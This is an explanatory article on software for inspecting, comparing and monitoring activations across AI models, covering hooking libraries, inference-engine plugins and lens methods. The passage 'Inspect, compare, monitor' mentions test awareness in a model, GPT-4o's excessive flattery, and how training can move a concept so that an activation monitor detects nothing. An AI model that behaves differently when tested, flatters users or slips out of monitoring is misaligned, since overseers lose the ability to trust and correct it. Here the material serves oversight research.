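# Software for inspecting, comparing and monitoring internal representations across AI models

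## What is a latent representation, and why can two models not be compared number by number?

A neural network, the kind of AI model behind chatbots and image classifiers, is a long chain of arithmetic steps. Training sets the constants in these steps, called parameters. When the model processes an input, each step produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next step. The parameters stay the same for every input, but the activations change because they carry whatever information about the input the network has extracted so far. Information in this form is a latent representation. It is called latent, meaning hidden, because it lies between the input and the output, where the user never sees it.

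Some software helps researchers find out what a single model's activations encode. Other programs compare two models to find differences, or track a chosen signal while a model trains or answers users. Academic researchers, AI developers and outside auditors use these tools, largely because a model's written output can be a poor guide to the computation that produced it. The difficulty for all of these tools is that the raw numbers have no fixed meaning outside the model they come from.

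### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. Given the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired.", a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, perhaps the seven words and the full stop. Each token has an ID number, which the model uses to look up one row in a large table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector of D numbers, where D is the model's width. The sentence is now a grid with eight rows and D columns.

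The rows then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks. An attention block brings information from the rows of earlier tokens into the row of the current one. A feed-forward block then transforms each row by itself. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, a paper on shrinking language models, write both blocks in the same form. With x for the rows, σ for the block's nonlinear operation, and small constant terms left out, the update is

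x ← x + σ(x W_in) W_out

Between blocks, a normalisation step rescales the numbers to a standard size. After the last layer, a final matrix, the head, converts each row into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks the next token from the scores at the final position.

The plus sign in the formula means that a block adds to the row instead of replacing it. Each token therefore has a single running vector, called the residual stream, that extends from the embedding to the head, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. According to a university course run by the Bau Lab, the idea comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

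The residual stream at one token and one layer is an activation vector. At the token "it", the vector starts from the same row of the embedding table as in any other sentence. Some layers later, the vector can also encode that "it" refers to the cat, because attention has carried that information over. In a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this eight-token sentence yields 8 × 32 = 256 such vectors, or a little over a million numbers, not counting activations inside the blocks.

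### Directions, features and steering

None of those million numbers is labeled with a meaning. Researchers first looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts and found that no such mapping existed, according to a lay guide to the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Looking at many coordinates together works better. The blog's example is a network with only three neurons. A researcher runs it on many texts about cats, averages the activations, and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from the origin to that point is a candidate "cat direction". To measure how strongly a new activation points that way, the researcher multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products: (1, 0, 0.5) scores 0.975, and (0, 1, 0) scores 0. In practice, researchers often subtract the average over texts without cats, so that the arrow does not just capture what all texts have in common.

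A direction is a line through activation space along which some property of the input varies. A feature is a direction that is active on inputs sharing some property. Researchers usually find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

Researchers can also write to a direction by steering, which means adding it to the activations in the middle of the computation and looking at how the output changes. In the best-known case, Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and when they turned it up, the model's text drifted towards the bridge. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast between reading and writing to separate two claims that the literature often conflates. A successful reading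 shows that the information is present at that layer, but it takes an intervention such as steering to show that later layers use it.

### Two working assumptions

Behind all this is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks encode concepts as directions. In its additive form an activation is a weighted sum,

h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where each W is the direction of one feature, each x is the strength of that feature on the current input, and b is a constant offset. The intuition goes back to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older language software assigned to whole words, where the step from "king" to "queen" came out close to the step from "man" to "woman". Even there the pattern depended on the test. Lee and colleagues report that one set of embeddings, GloVe, solved 75% of such analogies on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one.

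The evidence from newer models is similarly mixed, and sometimes it depends on how the researcher describes the feature. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear readouts of its activations could identify whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

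Other features cannot be relabelled this way. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie on a circle, and no single line can put them in order because Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. Researchers also found no linear form for some relations. Countries and their capitals often appear together in training text, and in two models the step from a country to its capital was linear, but the step from a company to its chief executive was not.

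*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak version, that some features are directions, has not been refuted, but Lee and colleagues object that it never could be, because any feature that turns out not to be a direction can be left out of the "some". They propose testing one claim at a time and naming the model, layer, feature and data each time. Most tool-builders assume linearity and check afterwards whether the direction is useful.

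The second assumption, superposition, is that models represent more features than they have dimensions. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, at strength 1, it reads as 1 and the other two read as −0.5, which a cutoff at zero removes. If two are active at strength 1, each reads as 0.5. If all three are active at that strength, they cancel out and the activation is zero, so the information is lost. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. It is also easier in large spaces, where randomly chosen directions are nearly at right angles to each other. Superposition would explain why single neurons are so hard to interpret. It depends on the first assumption, because comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions makes sense only if features are directions.

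### The rotation problem

Suppose now that two models each give a two-number activation to the same three inputs.

| Input | Model A | Model B | Cosine between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| truck | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 |

Model B is model A turned by 90 degrees, so every (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The distances stay the same. In both models, cat and dog are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, and truck is √5 ≈ 2.24 from each. But the cosine of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each item's arrow in model A is at right angles to its arrow in model B, so the cosine is 0 and the models appear to have nothing in common by this measure.

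A direction copied from one model to the other fails in the same way. In A, adding (−1, 1) to cat gives dog. In B, adding (−1, 1) to cat gives (−1, 2), which is 2 units from dog and farther away than cat was. Getting from cat to dog in B requires adding (−1, −1), which is A's direction after the same quarter turn.

Nothing in the training task forces a model to settle on one orientation, and Ashkboos and colleagues prove this for a whole transformer. Their proof applies an arbitrary rotation Q to a finished model. Multiplying the embedding table by Q rotates every token's starting vector. Multiplying each block's input matrix by the reverse rotation lets the block compute with the same numbers as before, and multiplying its output matrix by Q rotates what it adds to the residual stream. Reversing the rotation at the head then keeps every output identical, even though every vector in the residual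 stream has changed. The normalisation step does not interfere, because it divides by the vector's length, which a rotation does not change. LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction in the space. Models that use it must first be rewritten in a way that leaves their outputs unchanged.

No behavioural test could distinguish the two versions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that any quantity which changes under such a rewrite belongs to one particular setting of the parameters and gives no information about the function the model computes. Some parts of the network, such as ordinary attention, allow still more freedom. Attention compares tokens through pairs of vectors called queries and keys, and one can stretch or skew the queries in almost any way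 as long as the keys compensate, so even the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them have no fixed meaning.

Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some individual coordinates in real models carry special significance, which the theory does not predict, and provisionally attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. This is little help with comparison, since two models can both have special coordinates and still use them to represent different things. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes pairs of toy networks with 8, 16 or 32 neurons for 64 features that differed only in their random starting values. Where both networks in a pair had learned the same features, they had spread them over their neurons differently, and almost no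 neuron had a counterpart in the other network with a correlation above 0.5.

Real data shows a pattern similar to the one in the table. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, compared the vectors for about 20,000 English words in two separately trained sets of word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01. When they instead described each word by its cosines with 300 fixed anchor words in the same set and compared those descriptions, the average rose to 0.86. (In the toy case, cat's cosines with dog and truck are 0 and −0.71 in both models.) An average below 1 means that the two sets are not exact rotations of each other, and word embeddings are much simpler than a modern language model. Researchers still disagree about how closely the representations of larger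 models match, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace much of the disagreement to differences in how strict researchers' criteria are.

Anyone comparing two models must choose which differences to ignore. Allowing stretching and skewing as well as rotation makes it possible to turn any triangle in the plane into any other, so with three inputs almost any two models would "match".

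### Widths, layers, tokenizers and data

Rotation is the simpler case, because both models have the same number of coordinates. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) gives the example of a Persian cat that one image model represents with 512 numbers and another with 2,048. The cosine between those two lists is undefined. Models can also differ in depth. If one model has 32 layers and another has 48, layer 20 of the first has no obvious counterpart in the second.

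Comparing language models also requires deciding which vectors to pair, because one tokenizer may keep a word whole where another splits it into three tokens. When Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, they had to match up stretches of text before they could match any activations.

Differences in training data can leave one model with a feature that the other lacks, and no change of coordinates will supply it. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken classed a feature governing how closely Qwen's answers follow Chinese Communist Party narratives as exclusive to Qwen. A safety reviewer wants to see differences like this, so the software has to remove those that come only from orientation, width and tokenization without removing the real ones.

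### Inspect, compare, monitor

Inspection, one of the tools' three jobs, means finding out what a single model's activations encode. One safety question is whether a model represents the fact that it is being tested, because its good behavior in the test is weaker evidence if it does. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. According to Astral Codex Ten, the probe detected awareness of the test between 8 and 17% of the time.

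Developers can also compare models to check whether a new version has acquired a tendency that nobody thought to test for. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that comparing internals could hypothetically have flagged the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update before its public release.

Monitoring repeats the reading while a model trains or runs. In safety work, it is used to look for warning signs in the activations, such as a representation of deceiving the user, while the output still looks harmless. This requires the direction to keep its meaning, which Astral Codex Ten explains might not happen. Suppose developers penalise a model during training whenever its activations point along the cat direction (0.8, 0, 0.35), but its other tasks still reward it for using the concept. Training can then move the concept to another direction, and a monitor aimed at the old one will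 detect nothing. The mismatch of coordinates can therefore arise between two versions of the same model.

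## How does one piece of software reach inside many different models?

To compare or monitor activations, software first has to get them out of a running model. Most open-weight language models run on PyTorch, a programming framework in which a model is a tree of named parts called modules. Layer 16, for example, is a module that contains a smaller module for its feed-forward block, which contains another for the block's output matrix. PyTorch lets a researcher attach a function, called a hook, to any module. Each time the model runs that module, PyTorch calls the function and passes it the numbers going in or coming out. The function can save those numbers or replace them with different ones, which the model then uses in the rest of its computation.

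*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". A script attaches a hook to the output matrix of layer 16's feed-forward block. At the last token, the hook sets three of the numbers entering the matrix (positions 394, 5,490 and 8,929) to 10, and the model's next word becomes "lie". The script then removes the hook so that it doesn't alter later runs.

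### Why code breaks on the next model

Hooks work on any PyTorch model, but a script also needs the right path to the module. Most researchers load models through the Transformers library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and each architecture in the library has its own naming scheme. For example, the list of layers is at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama (Dumas, *nnterp*, 2025). A script written for one stops with an error on the other, which the researcher can fix in a minute.

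Differences in what a module returns are harder to notice. Some layers return a plain tensor, which is a grid of numbers with one slice for each text in the batch. Others return a tuple whose first item is that tensor, so researchers write `output[0]` to get it. In version 4.54 of the Transformers library, the Llama and Qwen layers switched from tuples to plain tensors. On a plain tensor, `output[0]` selects the first text in the batch and drops the rest, so a script can keep running on the wrong numbers. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

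### Reimplement, wrap or rename

TransformerLens, a library from 2022, originally supported many models by loading each one's parameters into a single transformer implementation with a fixed set of hook points. The name `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` therefore meant the residual stream entering the first layer in every model. These names are also used outside the library. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts published features, lists the location of one sparse autoencoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B as `blocks.7.hook_resid_post`, the residual stream leaving layer 7.

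The maintainers of TransformerLens had to reimplement every new architecture in a common form by hand, and any departure from the Hugging Face version could introduce bugs. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) reports that version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families and that requests for missing models kept accumulating. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, therefore no longer recommends reimplementation. It keeps the Hugging Face code and adds an adapter for each architecture. The adapter maps the architecture's parts onto a small set of standard components and attaches uniformly named hook points to them. The release covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

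Larson plans to remove the old implementation in the next major version. At release, the new one lacked the old one's options for spreading a model over several processors, and its support for Mamba, a design without attention, was only a proof of concept. Still, the single clean implementation was the library's main attraction, so the decision to abandon it is fairly strong evidence that reimplementation cannot keep up with the release of new architectures.

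NNsight wrapped each model's original code from the start. It works on any PyTorch network, including image models, and exposes the input, output and gradients of every module without changing how the model computes. But it keeps each model's own module names, so a script written for Llama fails on GPT-2.

nnterp adds standard names on top of NNsight. When a researcher loads a model, the library looks up the architecture and renames its modules, so that `model.layers_output[5]` returns the output of the same layer in GPT-2, Llama or Google's Gemma. It also unpacks the tuple if there is one. Dumas counts more than 50 model variants that work this way.

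The library runs several tests every time it loads a model. It checks that module outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights add up to 1, that changing an activation changes the output, and that skipping a layer does not let later tokens influence earlier ones. These tests caught the version 4.54 change on the day it came out. Dumas calls them sanity checks and warns that subtler bugs can get through. Access to attention weights is especially fragile because they are a variable in the middle of the Hugging Face code, and no module returns them reliably. If Hugging Face renames the variable, the hook breaks. Getting the weights also requires running a slower version of attention, since the fast versions never write out the full table of weights.

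TransformerLens 3.0 and nnterp have arrived at much the same design. Both keep the model's own code and add a dictionary of shared names on top of it.

### The intervention graph

A hook is a piece of code inside a running program, so it is awkward to send to a model on someone else's computer. NNsight solves this by turning the experiment into data. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues start from the standard description of a neural network as a computation graph with two kinds of nodes. Variable nodes (V) hold values, and apply nodes (A) are operations on those values. Every edge runs from a variable node to an apply node or the reverse.

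An experiment is a second, smaller graph with its own values V′ and operations A′. Two sets of edges connect it to the model:

getters G ⊆ V × A′ and setters S ⊆ V′ × A

A getter carries a value from the model into the experiment, and a setter carries a value from the experiment back into one of the model's operations. The Llama example goes through these steps:

1. The researcher opens a tracing block and writes `mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10`, as if the tensor were already there. NNsight records the line without running it.
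2. The recording becomes a graph. A getter fetches the input to layer 16's output matrix, one operation selects the three positions at the last token, another writes 10 into them, and a setter returns the edited tensor to the matrix. A second getter fetches the model's final output, which the researcher has marked with `.save()`.
3. NNsight can check the shapes of all these tensors before running the model, which catches many mistakes early.
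4. When the block closes, the model starts running. At layer 16, the experiment's operations take their turn, and the model continues from the edited values. The paper calls this interleaving.
5. The researcher gets back the saved output. Intermediate values that nobody marked do not come back.

The combined graph must not contain a loop. For example, a researcher cannot read layer 20 and write the result into layer 5 during the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 5. She would have to save the value and write it into layer 5 in a second run.

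This looks different to the user in later releases. The documentation for nnsight 0.8.4 describes the block as ordinary Python that runs alongside the model and receives the real tensor when the model reaches each module. So the user has to write the steps in the order the model performs them.

### Many experiments on one loaded model

With the setting `remote=True`, NNsight sends the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service that keeps large models loaded. Such a service is useful mainly because large models need so much memory. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a model with 530 billion parameters needs about 1 terabyte of memory on graphics processors (GPUs), so just loading it takes many GPUs across several machines. NDIF splits models as large as Llama 3.1 405B across GPUs, and many users run experiments on one shared copy of each model.

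Users can safely share one copy of a model only if they cannot disturb each other's results. The NDIF server therefore accepts only operations on a fixed list and gives users no direct access to the parameters. They can still simulate a parameter change by changing the activations it would affect. Garçon, an internal Anthropic system for the same purpose, instead lets researchers run arbitrary code, so each researcher needs a separate copy of the model.

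Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues first compared NNsight, without NDIF, with three other libraries on a single machine with four H100 GPUs. The task was activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. They used a batch of 32 sentences. The times below are in seconds.

| Library | Load GPT2-XL | Load Llama-3.1-8B | Patch GPT2-XL | Patch Llama-3.1-8B |
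|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.332 |
| NNsight | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.335 |

The paper calls the libraries comparable except for TransformerLens's loading time, which it attributes to converting parameters into the common format. But in the table, TransformerLens also took almost three times as long as the others to patch GPT2-XL. On Llama, the differences in patching time are too small to matter. These measurements predate TransformerLens 3.0, which no longer converts parameters by default.

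The remote tests ran the OPT family of models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, both on a cluster machine and through NDIF. On the cluster machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. On NDIF it was negligible because the model was already loaded, but communication added a roughly constant delay to each request. Remote execution was faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more. A model only needs to be loaded once per session, though, so a researcher with adequate hardware who runs hundreds of experiments in a session would gain much less.

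The last comparison was with Petals, which spreads a model over many participants' computers. On a private network with one GPU, the two systems processed ordinary text at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster at patching. Petals has to send activations to the user's computer for editing and then send them back, while NDIF edits them on the server and returns only the final measurement.

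### Putting hooks into fast serving engines

Hugging Face's code is easy to hook but slow. Companies that serve models to many users run them on engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which keep the GPUs busy by merging requests as they arrive. Merging makes activations harder to collect, because the engine joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, and anyone who saves the activations also needs to know which rows belong to which request.

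*vLLM-Lens*, a plugin for vLLM from a UK government code repository, reads the engine's table of where each request begins and ends, so it can steer one user's text while recording activations from another's in the same batch. When the engine splits a model's matrices across several GPUs, each GPU computes only part of a layer's result. The GPUs then combine the parts, after which they all hold the same residual stream, so the plugin records it from just one.

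*vLLM-Lens* compares how long different tools take to generate 1,000 text completions from a 30-billion-parameter model while saving one layer's residual stream. The plugin was 8.1 times faster than the Hugging Face code, 10.6 times faster than the version of NNsight that runs on vLLM, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM with no recording. The developers note that they tuned the plugin on the same cluster, and that a forthcoming version of NNsight matched its speed on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. They also ran three lie-detection probes over 371 examples on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on four machines.

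The tradeoff for this speed is that users can reach only the residual stream. vLLM's built-in extraction feature has a similar restriction, according to Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, which promotes a rival tool that also captures attention's internal vectors.

Neuronpedia's interp-engine, released on August 31, 2026, combines an engine's speed with a wider choice of hook points. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 standard hook points that keep the same names in models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. The software runs on vLLM by default and adds support for reading and writing at all 34 points. Lin reports that in Neuronpedia's own measurements, interp-engine had more than 40 times the throughput of the Hugging Face code on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open-weight model, and sped up a demonstration of one analysis on that model by about 7 times. Throughput counts tokens across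 many simultaneous requests, which may explain why the first figure is so much higher.

The accuracy checks matter more for anyone comparing models. Lin ran more than 50 models through interp-engine, the Hugging Face code and other interpretability engines, and compared the outputs. He found several incorrect outputs in the other engines and helped fix them. He does not name the engines or describe the errors, but the validation scripts are public, so others can rerun the comparison. If researchers were already relying on software with these errors, some published activations are probably wrong too, though nobody knows how many.

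### Three billion activations overnight

Training a sparse autoencoder on a large model requires activations from a huge amount of text. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, collected them from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire needed the activations at one layer for 3 billion tokens, or roughly half of English Wikipedia. At 100 tokens per second, collecting them would take about 347 days.

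Goodfire's engineers modified SGLang, an inference engine, to record a model's activations. They prepared all the texts in advance so that the model didn't have to generate any. An engine can process all the tokens of an existing text together, which is far faster than generating new text one token at a time. The model ran on eight GPUs, and the engineers recorded the residual stream just after the GPUs' partial results were combined, so they never had to assemble an activation from eight pieces.

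The slowest step was moving activations off the GPU. Making the model wait for each transfer to the computer's main memory would slow the engine down, so Goodfire's software first copies the activation to a reserved area of the GPU's own memory, which is quick. It also adds a note to a queue recording where the copy is and which tokens it came from. The model then moves on to the next batch while a separate process follows the queue and transfers the copies to main memory. Another process sorts each batch back into its original texts, compresses the data and writes it to disk. The sorting has to allow for long documents that the engine has cut into chunks and processed at different times.

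One eight-GPU machine handled 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines needed about six hours. Goodfire estimates that a more naive method on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week, which is a fairer baseline than 347 days. The company trained a sparse autoencoder on the results and used its features to steer the model's reasoning as the model wrote it.

The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes, or 11,000 bytes per token. The size of such a collection is easy to estimate in advance. For 100 million tokens from a model of width 4,096, with each number stored in 2 bytes,

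100,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.82 terabytes

for a single layer. All 32 layers of a model that size would take 26 terabytes, and a comparison of two such models would take 52, before anyone has looked at attention or the insides of the feed-forward blocks. Researchers therefore have to choose a layer before they know where the interesting information is, or else run the model again for each new question.

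### Adapters that declare what a model can supply

Standard names work only if every model has the parts they refer to. This is roughly true of language models but not of world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change. Some world models take actions as input and predict rewards. Others only fill in missing parts of an image and do not involve actions.

*One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) handles this by having each adapter declare what its model can do. Every adapter must supply four functions, which encode an observation, advance the model's internal state by a step, provide a starting state, and sample from the model's predictions. Five more are optional: decoding the state back into an image, predicting a reward, predicting whether the episode continues, choosing an action, and estimating how good a state is. The adapter lists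 which of these exist, and the software applies simple rules to the list. For example, a model that can choose actions must also accept them.

An analysis checks the list and skips any function the model lacks. DreamerV3, which learns to play games, has all five optional functions. PlaNet has a decoder and a reward predictor but no function for choosing actions, and I-JEPA, which learns from images alone, has none of the five. The same probing code can run on all three because it uses only the required functions.

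So far Challagundla and colleagues have studied only I-JEPA in depth. For the other families, the main evidence is that adapters exist. Some of these adapters rebuild the architecture without loading the published parameters, which brings back the risk of reimplementation. The preliminary timings are encouraging for monitoring. Inactive hook points raised the time per step from 202.5 to 227.4 milliseconds, about 12%. Recording every activation raised it to 1,360 milliseconds, which is too slow to leave on all the time.

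### When new designs outgrow the names

Some language models now also depart from the standard layout. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K2, a layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The name "feed-forward output" still applies, because the layer adds the experts' results together. But the router's scores have no counterpart in a standard model, and an expert has activations only for the tokens it received. Dumas lists access to router scores as future work for nnterp.

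DeepSeek V4 changes the residual stream itself. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes explanations of model architectures, it keeps four streams per token where earlier models had one. Each has a width of 7,168 in the Pro version and 4,096 in Flash. With r₁ to r₄ for the streams and f for an attention or feed-forward block, including its normalisation step, the update is

x = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + p₄r₄

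rᵢ ← Mᵢ₁r₁ + Mᵢ₂r₂ + Mᵢ₃r₃ + Mᵢ₄r₄ + qᵢ f(x)

The weights p merge the streams into one input for the block, the matrix M mixes the old streams with each other, and the weights q distribute the block's output among them. "The residual stream at layer 20" could mean one of the four streams, all four side by side, or the merged vector x. vLLM stores all four. In Flash that is 16,384 numbers per token, which raises the storage for 100 million tokens from 0.82 to 3.3 terabytes per layer.

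The plain sum of the streams is another candidate. Each row and column of M adds up to 1, so mixing moves information between streams without changing their total, and the total grows by addition as an ordinary residual stream does. But the blocks read the weighted sum x, which can differ between two tokens with the same total. A direction found in the total might therefore be absent from what the next block receives. Lin includes hook points for multiple residual streams in interp-engine, so researchers can fetch the streams in a consistent way, but someone comparing DeepSeek V4 with Llama still has to decide which of these vectors is the right counterpart to Llama's single stream.

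### Why two engines can disagree about one model

Two engines can return different numbers for the same model, text and hook name. One reason is that the older TransformerLens deliberately simplified a model's parameters as it loaded them, without changing the model's predictions. For models like GPT-2, this included centring each vector that a block writes to the residual stream, by subtracting the average of its coordinates from each one. For example, (5, 1, 3) becomes (2, −2, 0). GPT-2's normalisation step subtracts the average anyway, so the next block receives the same input with or without centring. But a probe that reads the first coordinate would return 5 without centring and 2 with it.

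By default, TransformerLens 3.0 does not change a model's parameters, so its activations match those of the Hugging Face code but differ from those of earlier TransformerLens versions. The migration guide describes this as the biggest change in behavior. A compatibility mode restores the old processing. Anyone using a probe trained on the old activations needs this mode, because without it the probe can still run but give wrong readings. The rotations described by Ashkboos and colleagues would cause the same problem.

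Rounding causes smaller differences. Computers store activations with limited precision, and bfloat16, a common 2-byte format, can't represent any number between 256 and 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 has the same result. Adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. Engines that divide the work differently among GPUs add numbers in different orders, so their results can differ slightly even when both are working correctly. An engine may also run a compressed copy of the model. *vLLM-Lens*, for example, reports tests on a version of GLM-5, a model with about 745 billion parameters, that uses only 8 bits per number.

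The remaining cause is an error in the adapter or the engine, which can be hard to tell apart from rounding if it affects only a few tokens or one type of layer. TransformerLens and interp-engine both check for such errors by running the same text through the Hugging Face code and comparing the results. Because the Hugging Face code is the reference, this check cannot detect mistakes in it.

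## How can a researcher read what a model's activations represent?

An activation is a list of several thousand numbers, and researchers have three main ways of making it readable. A lens turns it into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary, a sparse autoencoder turns it into a handful of active features, and a natural language autoencoder turns it into a few paragraphs of English. These three methods can reveal something nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe tests for one property that a researcher chose in advance.

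*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community blog, includes a useful test case in which Google's 34-layer Gemma-3-4B receives the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with "eight legs", the model presumably has to identify the animal first, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A good method for reading activations should find "spider" somewhere in the middle layers.

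### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's last step, normalisation followed by the head, to an activation h from an earlier layer. The result is a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W_U norm(h)

Here W_U is the head matrix and norm is the final normalisation. The method skips the remaining layers and requires no training. On the spider prompt, the lower layers shown in *J-Space* gave words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

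The logit lens works only if the earlier layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. Two layers of one model can differ in orientation, just as two models can. Suppose the head's row for "spider" is (0, 1) and its row for "the" is (1, 0), and a middle layer holds the activation (1, 0). The logit lens scores "the" at 1 and "spider" at 0. But if the remaining layers rotate activations by 90 degrees, (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), and the model's final scores are 1 for "spider" and 0 for "the".

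### What the Jacobian adds

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by measuring what the remaining layers do to an activation on average. Imagine nudging one coordinate of the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and recording how much each coordinate of the final residual stream changes in response. Repeating this for every coordinate gives a square table of rates of change, the Jacobian matrix. Software gets the same table from backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training. The Jacobian lens averages it over many texts:

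J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, tokens t, and tokens t′ ≥ t

scores = W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

If J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. In the toy case, J_ℓ is the quarter turn, so "spider" correctly gets the score of 1.

Averaging matters because the effect of an activation depends on the text around it. In a question about legs, a spider representation makes "eight" more likely, and in a story about phobias it might make "scream" more likely. Averaging over a thousand unrelated texts mostly removes these context-specific effects and should leave the tendency to make the word "spider" itself more likely at some point. The average includes later tokens because a model can represent a concept well before it outputs the word.

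On the same Gemma prompt, "spiders" appeared in the Jacobian lens's list at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24. At layer 25, the list shifted towards "legs" and "claws". The Jacobian lens therefore showed the animal several layers before the logit lens did.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts with known, unspoken intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens ranked the correct intermediate word higher than the logit lens did on all six. Its lead was small on two-step factual questions and larger on arithmetic, poetry and multilingual prompts. Both lenses beat the tuned lens, an older method that trains a map at each layer to predict the model's final output. On a prompt where the intermediate was "Mars" and the answer was "red", the tuned lens put "red" first from 38% of the way through the network, and "Mars" ended up lower in the list. Training a map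 to predict the answer doesn't require it to keep the steps that lead there. The Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout. The two differ when the layers are far from linear or the activations are not Gaussian.

Some of the lens's limitations follow from its construction. It has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" can only show up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by deriving a direction from a whole candidate phrase and comparing it with the activation. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" also doesn't show how the concepts are related. The readings are mostly noise in the early layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey,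 puts the most informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38 to 92% of the network's depth.

A more serious problem is how much the lens leaves out. Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations as sums of about 25 word directions, and these sums never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. In one experiment, the model read a passage with lines of roughly equal length. When it continued the passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared at twenty positions. A researcher who looked only at the first run could easily have concluded that the model was not tracking line length.

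### Replacing the spider with an ant

Each word in the lens corresponds to a direction in activation space, so researchers can test a reading by changing the activation along that direction. Gurnee and colleagues measured how far an activation extended along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". When they did this at every token of "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

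Across 50 two-step questions, the swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" direction might already contain a bit of "8", in which case the swap would itself supply part of the answer. The researchers therefore also swapped the answers directly. This worked only at later layers, by a median of about 17%, which is consistent with the model identifying the animal before it works out the number of legs.

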